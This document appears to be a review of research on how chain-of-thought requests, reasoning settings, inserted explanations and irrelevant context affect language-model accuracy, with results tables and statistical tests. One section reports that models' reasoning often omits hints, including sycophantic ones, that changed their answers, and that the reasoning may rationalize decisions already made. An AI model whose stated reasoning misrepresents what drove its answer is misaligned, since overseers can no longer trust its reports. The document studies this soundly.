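The figures before the arrows are for direct answers, and those after are for answers with reasoning. Guessing would score 50% on the letter strings and 20% on the faces.

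The vehicle task is the most relevant to critical facts, which are often exceptions to a rule that usually works. With reasoning, GPT-4o stopped improving at about eight correct labels out of ten. It kept applying the general rule, even though the prompt still contained feedback from earlier rounds with the right labels for the exceptions. Explicitly telling the model to match license plates removed the loss in accuracy.

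The most quoted result from this paper, a 36.3-point drop, compares two different models. On a subset of the letter strings, GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly, while OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7%. But GPT-4o scored 62.5% when it reasoned, so most of the gap seems to come from the reasoning.

Results on the other three tasks were mixed. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical inconsistencies from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. It made no significant difference to estimates of water levels in tilted cups, and it mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features. Because Liu and colleagues chose tasks where they expected reasoning to cause problems, we can't infer from their results how common such losses are in ordinary use.

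Reasoning can still lower scores in 2026 models. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters with one worked example in the prompt. Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 with reasoning off and 0.819 with it on.

### Reasoning and instruction following

A model can also solve the problem and then break a rule about how to present the answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Thinking Fails* using IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

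Li and colleagues read the responses and found that reasoning often helped models produce valid structure, such as JSON (a strict data format), and meet unusual word requirements. It hurt when the model focused on the content and neglected a simple rule, or added a helpful remark that broke one. While the models were answering, their attention to the words in the prompt that stated the rules was also lower than without reasoning.

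A request to reason changes the prompt as well as the procedure. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoided this problem with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose built-in reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights or the task prompt. These are the results on IFEval, in percent of prompts:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Corrected | Broken |
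|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5 | 59.0 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0 | 70.6 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1 | 73.8 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5 | 76.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2 | 73.9 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

The 14-billion-parameter model's average score hardly changed, but one prompt in ten switched between pass and fail. Across the five models, compliance improved by 5.3 points for rules that required counting or coordinating the whole response. It fell by 8.5 points for rules about exact local form, where one stray comma means failure. Much of that loss came from changes in answer length, and it shrank to about 2 points among answers of similar length. Senthil Kumar defined these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but the same split then appeared in all four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, three of which improved overall.

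Reasoning prompts can also make models worse at following strict output formats. At the hardest level of a spatial task in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), 11 of 13 models produced far less valid JSON when they reasoned. Mistral-7B's share of valid output fell from 70.4% to 7.3%, probably because the reasoning used up tokens that the model needed for the JSON. The effect on accuracy was mixed. On one level of the task, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 10.2% to 42.7% and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points.

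The best style of reasoning depends on the model. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, compared asking for an ordinary chain of thought with asking for very terse steps on 120 mathematics problems. Switching to terse steps corrected 20 of Phi-4 Mini Reasoning's answers and made 5 correct ones wrong. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it corrected 5 and made 37 wrong. On a smaller set of problems, most of Phi's gain came from questions where the longer reasoning had hit the output limit before the model finished, so Phi's higher score does not show that terse reasoning is better in itself.

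### What the request adds for reasoning models

By the end of 2024, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) to teach its o1 models to write a long chain of thought before every answer. Users can now set how much some models reason. As *Exstill* (2026) describes, OpenAI's reasoning models take an effort level from none to max, and Google's Gemini has a similar control. OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens as output tokens.

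Companies changed their advice accordingly. The Decoder reports that OpenAI told users not to write "think step by step" for its o-series models, because the models already do this. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the desired outcome and leaving out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) notes that developers now train ordinary models on so many step-by-step solutions that the models often write out steps unasked. In a test of the sentence "think step by step", the answers produced without it may therefore also include reasoning, which would make the request look useless even if the reasoning is valuable.

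In 2025, Meincke and colleagues at Wharton's Generative AI Labs tested the request on reasoning models and found minimal benefit, according to Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*. Salah and Muneer ran their own test with xAI's Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They used four temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is, and put "Solve this step by step" in front of half the prompts. With built-in reasoning on, the results were:

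| Temperature | Problem only | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| 0.4 | 59.0% | 53.8% |
| 0.7 | 59.0% | 51.3% |
| 1.0 | 51.3% | 59.0% |

Across all temperatures, Grok solved 87 of 156 problems without the request to reason and 85 of 156 with it. The request didn't make accuracy steadier either, since accuracy ranged from 51.3% to 59.0% both with and without it. Salah and Muneer conclude that the best prompt depends on the temperature, but they have too little data to support this. The largest gap is three problems out of 39, and the model answered each problem only once per condition. Switching on the built-in reasoning, by contrast, raised accuracy from 7% to 55%.

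With a reasoning model, the reasoning setting matters much more than a sentence in the prompt asking the model to reason. The setting also takes more tokens and time. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), reasoning made Qwen3.5-27B produce 21 times as many tokens and made some other models more than ten times slower, while average performance rose only moderately.

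Whether reasoning first is worth the extra time depends on the model. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested models on eye charts. Grok's thinking mode raised its accuracy from 64.1% to 96.6%, but also raised the median time per trial from 8 seconds to 85. GPT was slower and less accurate when thinking, scoring 93.3% in 104 seconds compared with 97.0% in 70 seconds in its fast mode. Raising the effort may add almost nothing at the highest settings. In *GIM*, the difference between GPT 5.4 Pro's highest setting and the one below it was within the margin of error.

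### Stated reasons and actual causes

A chain of thought is not guaranteed to be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. The model produces its reasoning in the same way as any other text, so the reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer and include things that did not. For example, a model may mention a patient's allergy in its reasoning without taking it into account in its answer. Wei and colleagues found that two of 50 correct answers followed from faulty reasoning.

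*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often models' chains of thought acknowledge something that influenced their answers. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, added hints pointing to an answer, and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint when it changed the model's answer. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For hints that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the rate was 53.9%.

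Some of the answers may have changed by chance, so that there was no influence for the model to report. That could explain part of the shortfall, but it seems unlikely to explain a reporting rate below 40%. Even with the best of these models, a reader of the reasoning would miss about one in ten of the hints that changed an answer.

Models also make the opposite error of mentioning something without acting on it. Senthil Kumar scored how closely each chain of thought dealt with the rule the response had to follow. For rules that required planning, this score had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with whether the final answer obeyed the rule. On average, the score was highest in cases where the model obeyed the rule with reasoning off and broke it with reasoning on.

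Sometimes the decision seems to come before the reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studied how four models decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the decision hardly varied however the model continued. The paper concludes that the text largely rationalizes a choice the model has already made. This may not hold for a long calculation, where the answer depends on intermediate results the model has not yet written.

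Reasoning doesn't reliably stop misleading context from swaying a model either. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), specious numbers in a source swayed three Claude models and Qwen3-32B about as much as a plausible research method did, whether thinking was on or off.

A better test of whether a model used a fact is to change that fact and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Suppose a model recommends azithromycin for an infection and explains that the patient is allergic to penicillin. If it still recommends azithromycin in nearly every run after the allergy is deleted from the prompt, the allergy probably did not determine the choice, even though the explanation cited it. If it switches to amoxicillin, a form of penicillin, the allergy did affect the original recommendation.

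## Explanations inserted into the text of a question

A developer can also put an explanation inside the question, right after the sentence it explains. Yu and colleagues tested this by adding one short text to a passage at a time and recording which answers changed. They also tried blank space, repetition and paraphrase, which gives some idea of how much an explanation's content matters.

### Five kinds of insertion

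All three datasets in the study put a passage of several sentences before the question. MedQA describes a patient and asks a medical exam question. The researchers used the five MMLU subjects with the longest questions, which are three history courses, law and medicine. DRUID presents a claim with evidence, and the model judges whether the evidence supports or refutes it. The seven open-weight models range from OLMo-1b (1 billion parameters) to Qwen-72b (72 billion).

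The legal question about the mother's testimony and the driver's offer to pay medical bills comes from MMLU. One sentence in its passage states that she has to testify about her conversation with the man at the hospital. These are the five texts that could follow it, in brief:

| Insertion | Text added after the sentence |
|---|---|
| Blank filler | Spaces, to the same length as the sentence |
| Repeat | The same sentence again |
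| Paraphrase | The same statement with a few words changed |
| Self-explanation | The testimony is crucial for establishing that the man admitted liability. |
| Stronger model's explanation | The mother takes the stand and describes what the man said to her soon after the accident. |

The tested model wrote the self-explanations. GPT-5.4-Mini, a more capable model from OpenAI, wrote the paraphrases and the other explanations. The researchers showed the explaining model only the passage, not the question or the options, so that the explanations would not reveal the answer.

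The explanations can still be wrong despite this precaution. The self-explanation hints at a wrong option, because US federal rules of evidence do not allow an offer to pay medical bills as proof of liability. GPT-5.4-Mini's explanation avoids that mistake but mostly restates the sentence and contains no law.

MedQA's 1,270 passages have about seven sentences each, which gives 8,998 versions for each model and kind of insertion. The accuracy figures are averages over all insertion positions. The researchers took the option to which the model gave the highest probability instead of having it write out an answer, so random variation between repeated answers does not affect the results.

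### The sign-randomization test

An insertion can raise accuracy by moving the model toward the right answers, or just by disturbing its answers without favoring the right ones. If more wrong answers than right ones are close calls, disturbing them all corrects more answers than it spoils. This second kind of gain would recur whenever the experiment was repeated, so an ordinary significance test can't distinguish it from the first. Yu and colleagues designed the sign-randomization test to tell the two apart.

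The test starts from the margin between the right option and the best wrong one:

$$m = \log p(\text{right option}) - \log p(\text{best wrong option})$$

The margin is positive when the model answers correctly and negative when it does not. The researchers calculate it with and without the insertion, and the difference is the insertion's effect. They then randomize the sign of each effect, keeping its size, add it to the original margin, and count how many wrong answers would have become right and how many right answers would have become wrong.

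Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.40 and the best wrong option 0.45, for a margin of −0.12. Inserting an explanation changes the probabilities to 0.46 and 0.40 and the margin to +0.14, a change of +0.26. The table adds a second invented question, which the model answered correctly without the explanation.

| | Original margin | Change | Margin if the sign stays | Margin if the sign reverses |
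|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | −0.12 | +0.26 | +0.14 (corrected) | −0.38 (still wrong) |
| Second question | +0.20 | +0.26 | +0.46 (still right) | −0.06 (broken) |

The researchers repeat the random draw 1,000 times to get a range of results for changes that are as large as the real ones but have no consistent direction. An insertion passes if the number of answers it corrects is above the 95% range for corrected answers and the number it breaks is not above the 95% range for broken answers.

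A wrong answer can become right only if its margin moves far enough to cross zero. If the direction were random, half of the moves that large would go toward the right answer. To pass, an insertion must move clearly more than half of them that way. Among answers that were right to begin with, clearly more than half of the equally large moves must not go toward a wrong answer.

### Results on medical questions

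The table shows the effect of GPT-5.4-Mini's explanations on MedQA, in percent. The next-to-last column is the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the signs were random.

| Model | Baseline | With explanation | Corrected | Broken | Change with random signs | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1b | 21.2 | 25.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 | +2.1 | No |
| Llama-3b | 52.9 | 54.9 | 12.4 | 10.4 | +1.1 | Yes |
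| Gemma-4b | 45.7 | 55.0 | 14.1 | 4.7 | +4.7 | No |
| OLMo-7b | 40.6 | 47.6 | 15.5 | 8.5 | +3.5 | No |
| Llama-8b | 53.6 | 52.2 | 10.7 | 12.1 | −2.0 | No |
| Gemma-27b | 67.0 | 73.9 | 9.7 | 2.8 | +3.1 | Yes |
| Qwen-72b | 73.4 | 76.8 | 6.3 | 2.9 | −0.1 | Yes |

Accuracy rose for six of the seven models, by 2.0 to 9.3 points. Gemma-4b gained the most but failed the test because the real explanations broke 4.7% of its answers, while random signs broke 3.5% on average, with a range that ended at 3.8%. OLMo-7b gained 7.0 points and failed for the same reason. Llama-3b gained only 2.0 points but passed, because random signs would have broken as many of its answers as the explanations did (10.4%).

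Self-explanations raised five models' accuracy on MedQA by 0.3 to 3.7 points. OLMo-1b gained the most, but its gain probably has little to do with the explanations. Its baseline accuracy is about chance, and blank filler raised it by 3.5 points.

Repeating a sentence lowered Llama-8b's accuracy on MedQA from 53.6% to 43.2%. It corrected 3.9% of the model's answers and turned 14.4% from right to wrong. Inserting blank filler instead lowered accuracy to 46.3%, so most of the drop seems to come from interrupting the passage rather than from reading a sentence twice. On the other two datasets, repetition lowered the same model's accuracy by less than half a point. For the four models outside the Llama family, leaving aside OLMo-1b, repetition changed MedQA accuracy by about a point at most.

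These results look inconsistent with those of Leviathan and colleagues, who repeated the whole prompt and found many gains and no losses. The position of the question may explain the difference. When the whole prompt appears twice, the second copy of the passage comes after the question, so the model can process it in light of the question. A sentence repeated in the middle of a passage still comes before the question, as does the blank filler. In *Reading Between the Dots*, filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer.

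Even full repetition doesn't help on every test. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *PARTREP* that it raised the small model Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MedQA from 47.5% to 51.0% but lowered its accuracy on MMLU from 62.5% to 60.3%.

GPT-5.4-Mini's explanations helped much less outside MedQA. On MMLU, they changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.9 points. On DRUID, they raised three models' accuracy by a point or less and lowered OLMo-7b's from 85.0% to 77.0%. They probably helped more on MedQA because its patient descriptions leave a lot to interpret. A strong model can explain what a symptom usually indicates without seeing the question, and a small model may not know this.

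Across all models and datasets, GPT-5.4-Mini's explanations passed the test in 8 of 21 cases and self-explanations in 6. Repetition and blank filler each passed in 4, and paraphrases in 2.

### Which answers change

Most answers that changed had been close to the decision boundary, where the margin is zero. The answers that became correct and those that became wrong moved by similar amounts in opposite directions. Answers that stayed the same mostly had large margins, and the insertions shifted those margins only slightly on average. Explanations moved the margins more than blank filler did, in both directions.

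Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with much smaller edits. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, they added typos to French questions and removed accents and apostrophes. They sorted each model's correct answers into four groups by the gap in probability between the top two options. In all six models they tested, the edits made the largest share of answers wrong in the group with the smallest gap.

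In these close calls, an explanation can correct an answer when inserted after one sentence but not after the next. Insertions that corrected a MedQA answer at one or more positions did so at 55% of the positions in the passage, on average. Insertions that made a correct answer wrong did so at 57%. On the other two datasets, the figures were between 41% and 46%.

Yu and colleagues could not predict which positions would work. They tried ten features of the sentence just before the insertion, including its length, its readability, its use of negation and pronouns, and how many words it shared with the question. For each feature, they calculated how often a sentence where the insertion changed the answer had a higher value than one where it did not. A useless feature would score 0.5, and all ten scored between 0.48 and 0.54. Inserting the text after the last sentence, just before the question,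 was usually no better than choosing another position at random.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the comparison pools sentences from all the questions. A developer has to choose among the sentences of one passage, and pooling could hide a feature that helps with that choice.

The model's own probabilities may be a better guide to where an explanation should go than the wording of the sentence. Widjaja and colleagues trained a small component to pick out the 15% of words and word pieces that were hardest for a model to predict, and repeated only those at the end of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-3B, this raised average accuracy on seven tests from 66.9% to 68.3%, almost as much as repeating everything (68.5%). Repeating random or easily predicted words helped much less. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) uses a model's internal states to predict whether repeating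 an assertion will change its answer, and the predictions were correct in the two cases it describes in detail. Neither method chooses where to put an explanation, but both suggest that Yu and colleagues may have failed to find good positions because of the features they tried.

### Gains that fail the test

A gain that fails the sign-randomization test can still be useful to someone who uses Gemma-4b for questions like those in MedQA. The explanations corrected three answers for every one they broke, and the gain of 9.3 points is far too large to be an accident of which 1,270 questions were in the test. Gemma-4b would easily pass the McNemar test, a more standard method that Leviathan and colleagues used. That test compares only the numbers of corrected and broken answers.

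The failure doesn't show that Gemma-4b's gain has no direction either. Random signs account for 4.7 of its 9.3 points. The remaining 4.6 points are more than the same calculation leaves for any of the three models that passed: 3.8 for Gemma-27b, 3.5 for Qwen-72b and 0.9 for Llama-3b. Gemma-4b failed because the test sets a separate limit on broken answers, which applies no matter how many answers are corrected.

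The ratio of corrected to broken answers seems more useful than the pass mark for deciding whether to use the explanations. With Gemma-4b, they are worth using unless a broken answer does more than three times as much harm as a corrected one does good. With Llama-3b, the threshold is only 1.2 times, even though that model passed. If the broken answers include one about a drug allergy, both ratios may be too low.

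The test adds some indication of whether a gain will carry over to other questions. The part of a gain that random signs can produce depends on having more wrong answers than right ones near the boundary, and that balance could reverse with easier questions or a better model. Llama-8b, which had a higher baseline than Gemma-4b, would have lost 2.0 points from random changes of the same size. A developer whose gain fails the test therefore has more reason to measure it again after changing the model or the type of question.

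The pass marks are not very precise. Blank filler passed with Gemma-4b because it corrected 2.1% of answers and the random range ended at 1.9%. The test draws a separate sign for each position, which would be right only if insertions in the same passage had unrelated effects. But when blank filler corrected one of OLMo-1b's MedQA answers at at least one position, it did so at an average of 92% of the positions in that passage. For models that behave like this, the ranges are probably too narrow, and results just outside them are weak evidence. With 105 combinations of model, dataset and insertion, we would expect two or three to pass by chance. 24 passed, which suggests that at least some of the effects have a real direction.

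A more basic practical objection to the best-performing method is that a developer who can have GPT-5.4-Mini explain each sentence could also have it answer the question. The study does not compare these two options.

### Frontier models

The seven models are small or old by late 2026 standards. Yu and colleagues left out reasoning models because a chain of thought could interact with the inserted text. They also tested only questions with fixed answer options, so the results may not apply to longer written answers.

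The gains from GPT-5.4-Mini's explanations are unlikely to carry over to frontier models. They seem to depend on the explanations containing information that the tested model lacks, and there is no much stronger model to write such explanations for a frontier model. A frontier model could write its own, but self-written explanations did little for Qwen-72b, the largest model in the study, which gained 0.3 points on MedQA and 0.7 on DRUID and lost 1.1 on MMLU. A reasoning model also already writes something similar before it answers. An explanation from a person could still help if it supplies information the model lacks, such as how a particular hospital records its test results.

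The instability of uncertain answers is more likely to carry over. Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to questions for models as recent as GPT-5.5. They found that a model's baseline uncertainty was modestly related to how much its accuracy on a question changed, but hardly at all to whether accuracy rose or fell. Reasoning reduced these changes but didn't eliminate them.

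## Irrelevant text placed before a question

Prompts often contain text irrelevant to the question, such as old conversation turns or web pages that a search returned by mistake. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, one irrelevant sentence could greatly lower a model's accuracy. Many newer models keep roughly the same average accuracy even with thousands of irrelevant words in the prompt, but some of their answers still change.

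### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, a test built by adding one sentence to each of 100 school mathematics problems. One problem asks for the age of Jessica, who is six years older than Claire. The added sentence compares Jessica's age with that of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the answer.

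Using a chain of thought, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of those altered by adding irrelevant text. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentences were on the topic of the problem and 80.7% when they were unrelated. Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4% to 77.8%.

The model solved every altered version of only 6 of the 100 problems. A count this low is possible even with few errors, because each problem had about 40 versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

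*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a test called GSM-NoOp, which adds clauses that seem more relevant. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is still 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

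Irrelevant clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. The small model Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that the models match patterns from their training data and do not really reason.

However, some of the problems are ambiguous. One is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer does not account for the donation, but a person might reasonably think the question is about the food left over. The scores also cannot establish how the models reason. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) points out that tests of this kind do not locate the failure inside the model's computation.

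### Newer models on similar tests

Irrelevant statements affect some recent models much more than others. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 unneeded rules to logic problems. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 50.4%, and the newer Qwen3.5-27B's from 97.2% to 87.9%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models with smaller declines. Adding 600 tokens of filler instead of the extra rules barely affected Qwen3-32B, so most of its drop came from the rules' content rather than the added length.

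In a test of only 60 problems from *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bangla, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 still worked irrelevant details into their reasoning. Strong models can also differ a lot in related tests. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the format of competition problems without adding irrelevant sentences, and average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 but by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus.

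The remedy from 2023 may not work as well for other models and tasks. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a prompting remedy for one type of distractor raised Qwen3-4B's scores on seven tests and lowered them on four, with no change larger than 4.3 points.

### Ten thousand tokens of made-up words

The distractors in these tests resemble part of the problem, so a model can mistake them for something it should use. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues instead tested strings of three to eight random letters, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", which a model could not mistake for evidence. They removed any strings that were common English words and put about 10,000 tokens of the rest in a separate message before the question.

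The questions came from four benchmarks: 500 from MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), 190 from GPQA (graduate-level science), 500 from Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult expert questions) and 500 from SimpleQA (short factual questions). Eight models each answered every question 20 times without the made-up words and 20 times with them, twice for each of ten sets of words. Six of the models ran without reasoning. Reasoning can't be switched off in the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so they ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

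For each question $i$, let $s_{i0}$ be the model's chance of answering correctly with no added text, and $s_{ij}$ its chance with the added text $j$. The average effect on that question is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

Instability is the average size of this effect over all $N$ questions, regardless of its direction:

$$\text{Instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

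Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the tenth of questions that the added text harms most. If $T$ is the set of those $m$ questions,

$$\text{Worst-tail degradation} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in T} \Delta_i$$

Suppose a test has ten questions. The added text lowers a model's chance of answering one question correctly from 90% to 50%, raises it on another from 40% to 80%, and has no effect on the other eight. Average accuracy does not change, but instability is 8 points and worst-tail degradation is 40 points.

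Both measures would be above zero even if the added text had no effect, because answers vary between repeated attempts. This variation especially inflates worst-tail degradation, which selects the questions with the largest apparent losses.

To correct for chance, Zhang and colleagues drew random samples from the answers given without added text and treated some of them as if they had been given with it. They did this 1,000 times, calculated the average of both measures, and subtracted those averages from the observed values. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the observed worst-tail degradation was 36.8 points and the average from chance alone was 10.6, which leaves 26.2.

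Another check used half of the answers to find the worst-hit questions and the other half to measure the loss. The loss was slightly larger than the subtraction had given in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, so the subtraction does not seem to exaggerate the problem.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

These are the corrected results on MMLU-Pro. Baseline accuracy is in percent and the other columns are in percentage points.

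| Model | Baseline accuracy | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
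| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's average did not change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On the tenth of questions with the largest losses, its chance of a correct answer fell by about 20 points. Across all four benchmarks, the average changed by less than one point in 21 of the 32 combinations.

The highest worst-tail degradation was 53.2 points, for Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, where average accuracy fell by only 3.0 points. The highest instability was 13.6 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the same benchmark, but gains outweighed losses in that case, and the made-up words raised the model's average accuracy by 8.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a clear average loss of 5.9 points on SimpleQA.

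GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models that ran without reasoning. Its instability was at most 4.9 points on any benchmark, and its worst-tail degradation was at most 12.2. Some other low figures are weaker evidence of stability. GPT-4.1 had a worst-tail degradation of only 5.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it answered only 3.8% of those questions correctly to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

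Some of the affected questions are very easy, such as one that asks for 22 / 2 + 9. Without the made-up words, GPT-5.4 first answered 19, then worked through the sum and changed its answer to 20. With them, it calculated 11 + 9 as 19 and did not correct the mistake. Another question asks which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. GPT-5.4 chose Z, which is not a vowel, when it saw the question alone, but correctly chose E when the made-up words came first.

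Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the errors on questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy had changed by more than 20 points. Of the errors that appeared with the added text, 62% on MMLU-Pro were mistakes in calculation or in carrying out the final step, and 96% on SimpleQA were factual errors.

### Which questions change

Knowing which questions irrelevant text affects in one model barely helps predict which it will affect in another. On both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise alone does not explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues split one model's MMLU-Pro answers into two halves and compared the changes, the correlation averaged 0.73. The effects are therefore fairly reproducible within a model, but a list of questions that one model gets wrong because of irrelevant text is of little use for testing another.

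The correlation between a model's uncertainty about a question and the size of the change was 0.21 when the researchers used separate sets of answers to measure the two. Measurement noise would have limited it to about 0.43. The link had seemed strong before they separated the answers. Uncertainty hardly predicted the direction of the change, and ambiguity in the question predicted neither size nor direction.

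A developer can therefore use repeated answers to find questions where irrelevant text is more likely to matter, but not to tell whether removing the text would help. A correlation of 0.21 also leaves many exceptions, so irrelevant text may still cause a large change even when a model's repeated answers agree.

A model can become more accurate but less steady when irrelevant text comes before the question. Post-training, the stage that turns a basic text predictor into an assistant, raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 12B on MMLU from 58.5% to 78.5%, but it also raised the model's worst-tail degradation from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

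### Context type, length and reasoning

Because made-up words are rare in real prompts, Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with random real tokens, random web pages and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 unrelated questions from the same benchmark. All of them made its answers unstable. The conversation caused the most instability, which the researchers suggest is because it most resembles the actual task. But no type of text was consistently the most harmful, since the made-up words caused the highest worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro and the lowest on SimpleQA.

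The different types of text affected some of the same questions. The average correlation between their effects was 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

As few as ten tokens of made-up words caused some instability. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's leveled off after 100. Length also changed which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the effects of 10 and 100 tokens was 0.59, but between 10 and 10,000 it was only 0.08. Shortening a prompt may therefore reduce the total change while causing errors on questions that the model answered correctly with the longer prompt.

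Reasoning helped considerably. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both measures, but raising it from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. At high effort, calculation errors mostly disappeared, and the remaining errors often came from solving the wrong problem or applying the wrong rule.

GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning, so the researchers asked it to think step by step. The standard prompt had asked for an answer with a brief explanation. The table shows the results in percentage points.

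| Benchmark | Instability, standard prompt | Instability, step by step | Worst-tail degradation, standard prompt | Worst-tail degradation, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 | 1.3 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| GPQA | 5.6 | 2.3 | 22.7 | 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |

On MMLU-Pro, the request raised GPT-4.1's baseline accuracy only from 78.0% to 81.2%, but it cut worst-tail degradation by two-thirds. Average accuracy alone therefore doesn't show most of this benefit. The smaller improvement on SimpleQA makes sense, since extra steps can reveal an arithmetic error more easily than a wrongly recalled fact.

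### Filling the context window

*Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025) reports much larger losses in tests of 13 models on GSM8K problems. For ten of the models, the researchers added Wikipedia pages, financial documents and news articles, filling up to 90% of the context window, the most text a model can process at once. Accuracy fell by an average of 55.9 percentage points. GPT-4o lost 62.5 points, while o1-preview, the only reasoning model, lost 3.6.

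Several features of this test make the losses larger than most users should expect. The documents came after the question, and the prompt introduced them as context that might be useful. The models also gave no answer about 30% of the time, often because they got stuck repeating themselves. These missing answers could account for up to about half of the average loss. Llama-3.1-8B never answered, so its 75-point loss doesn't show whether it could still do the arithmetic.

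Shorter additions had much smaller effects. Across all 13 models, harmless details about the people in the problem lowered accuracy by an average of 7.0 points, and odd instructions, such as adding a color before every adjective, lowered it by 8.5 points. Using both the details and the instructions lowered it by 12.9 points. The test had only 56 questions per condition, and the researchers usually ran each question only once. Each question is worth 1.8 points, so a loss of a few points for one model could easily be chance.

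Adding an odd instruction to a prompt can lead a model to the right answer. In one problem, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday, six times as far on Tuesday, and 41 miles in total by the end of Wednesday. With the original prompt, the model answered that he walked 11 miles on Wednesday. When it was also told to put an exclamation mark after every sentence, it wrote out the steps and got the correct answer of 13. Chatziveroglou and colleagues noticed that several models started reasoning step by step after additions like this, without being told to.

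### Length when the model can still find the facts

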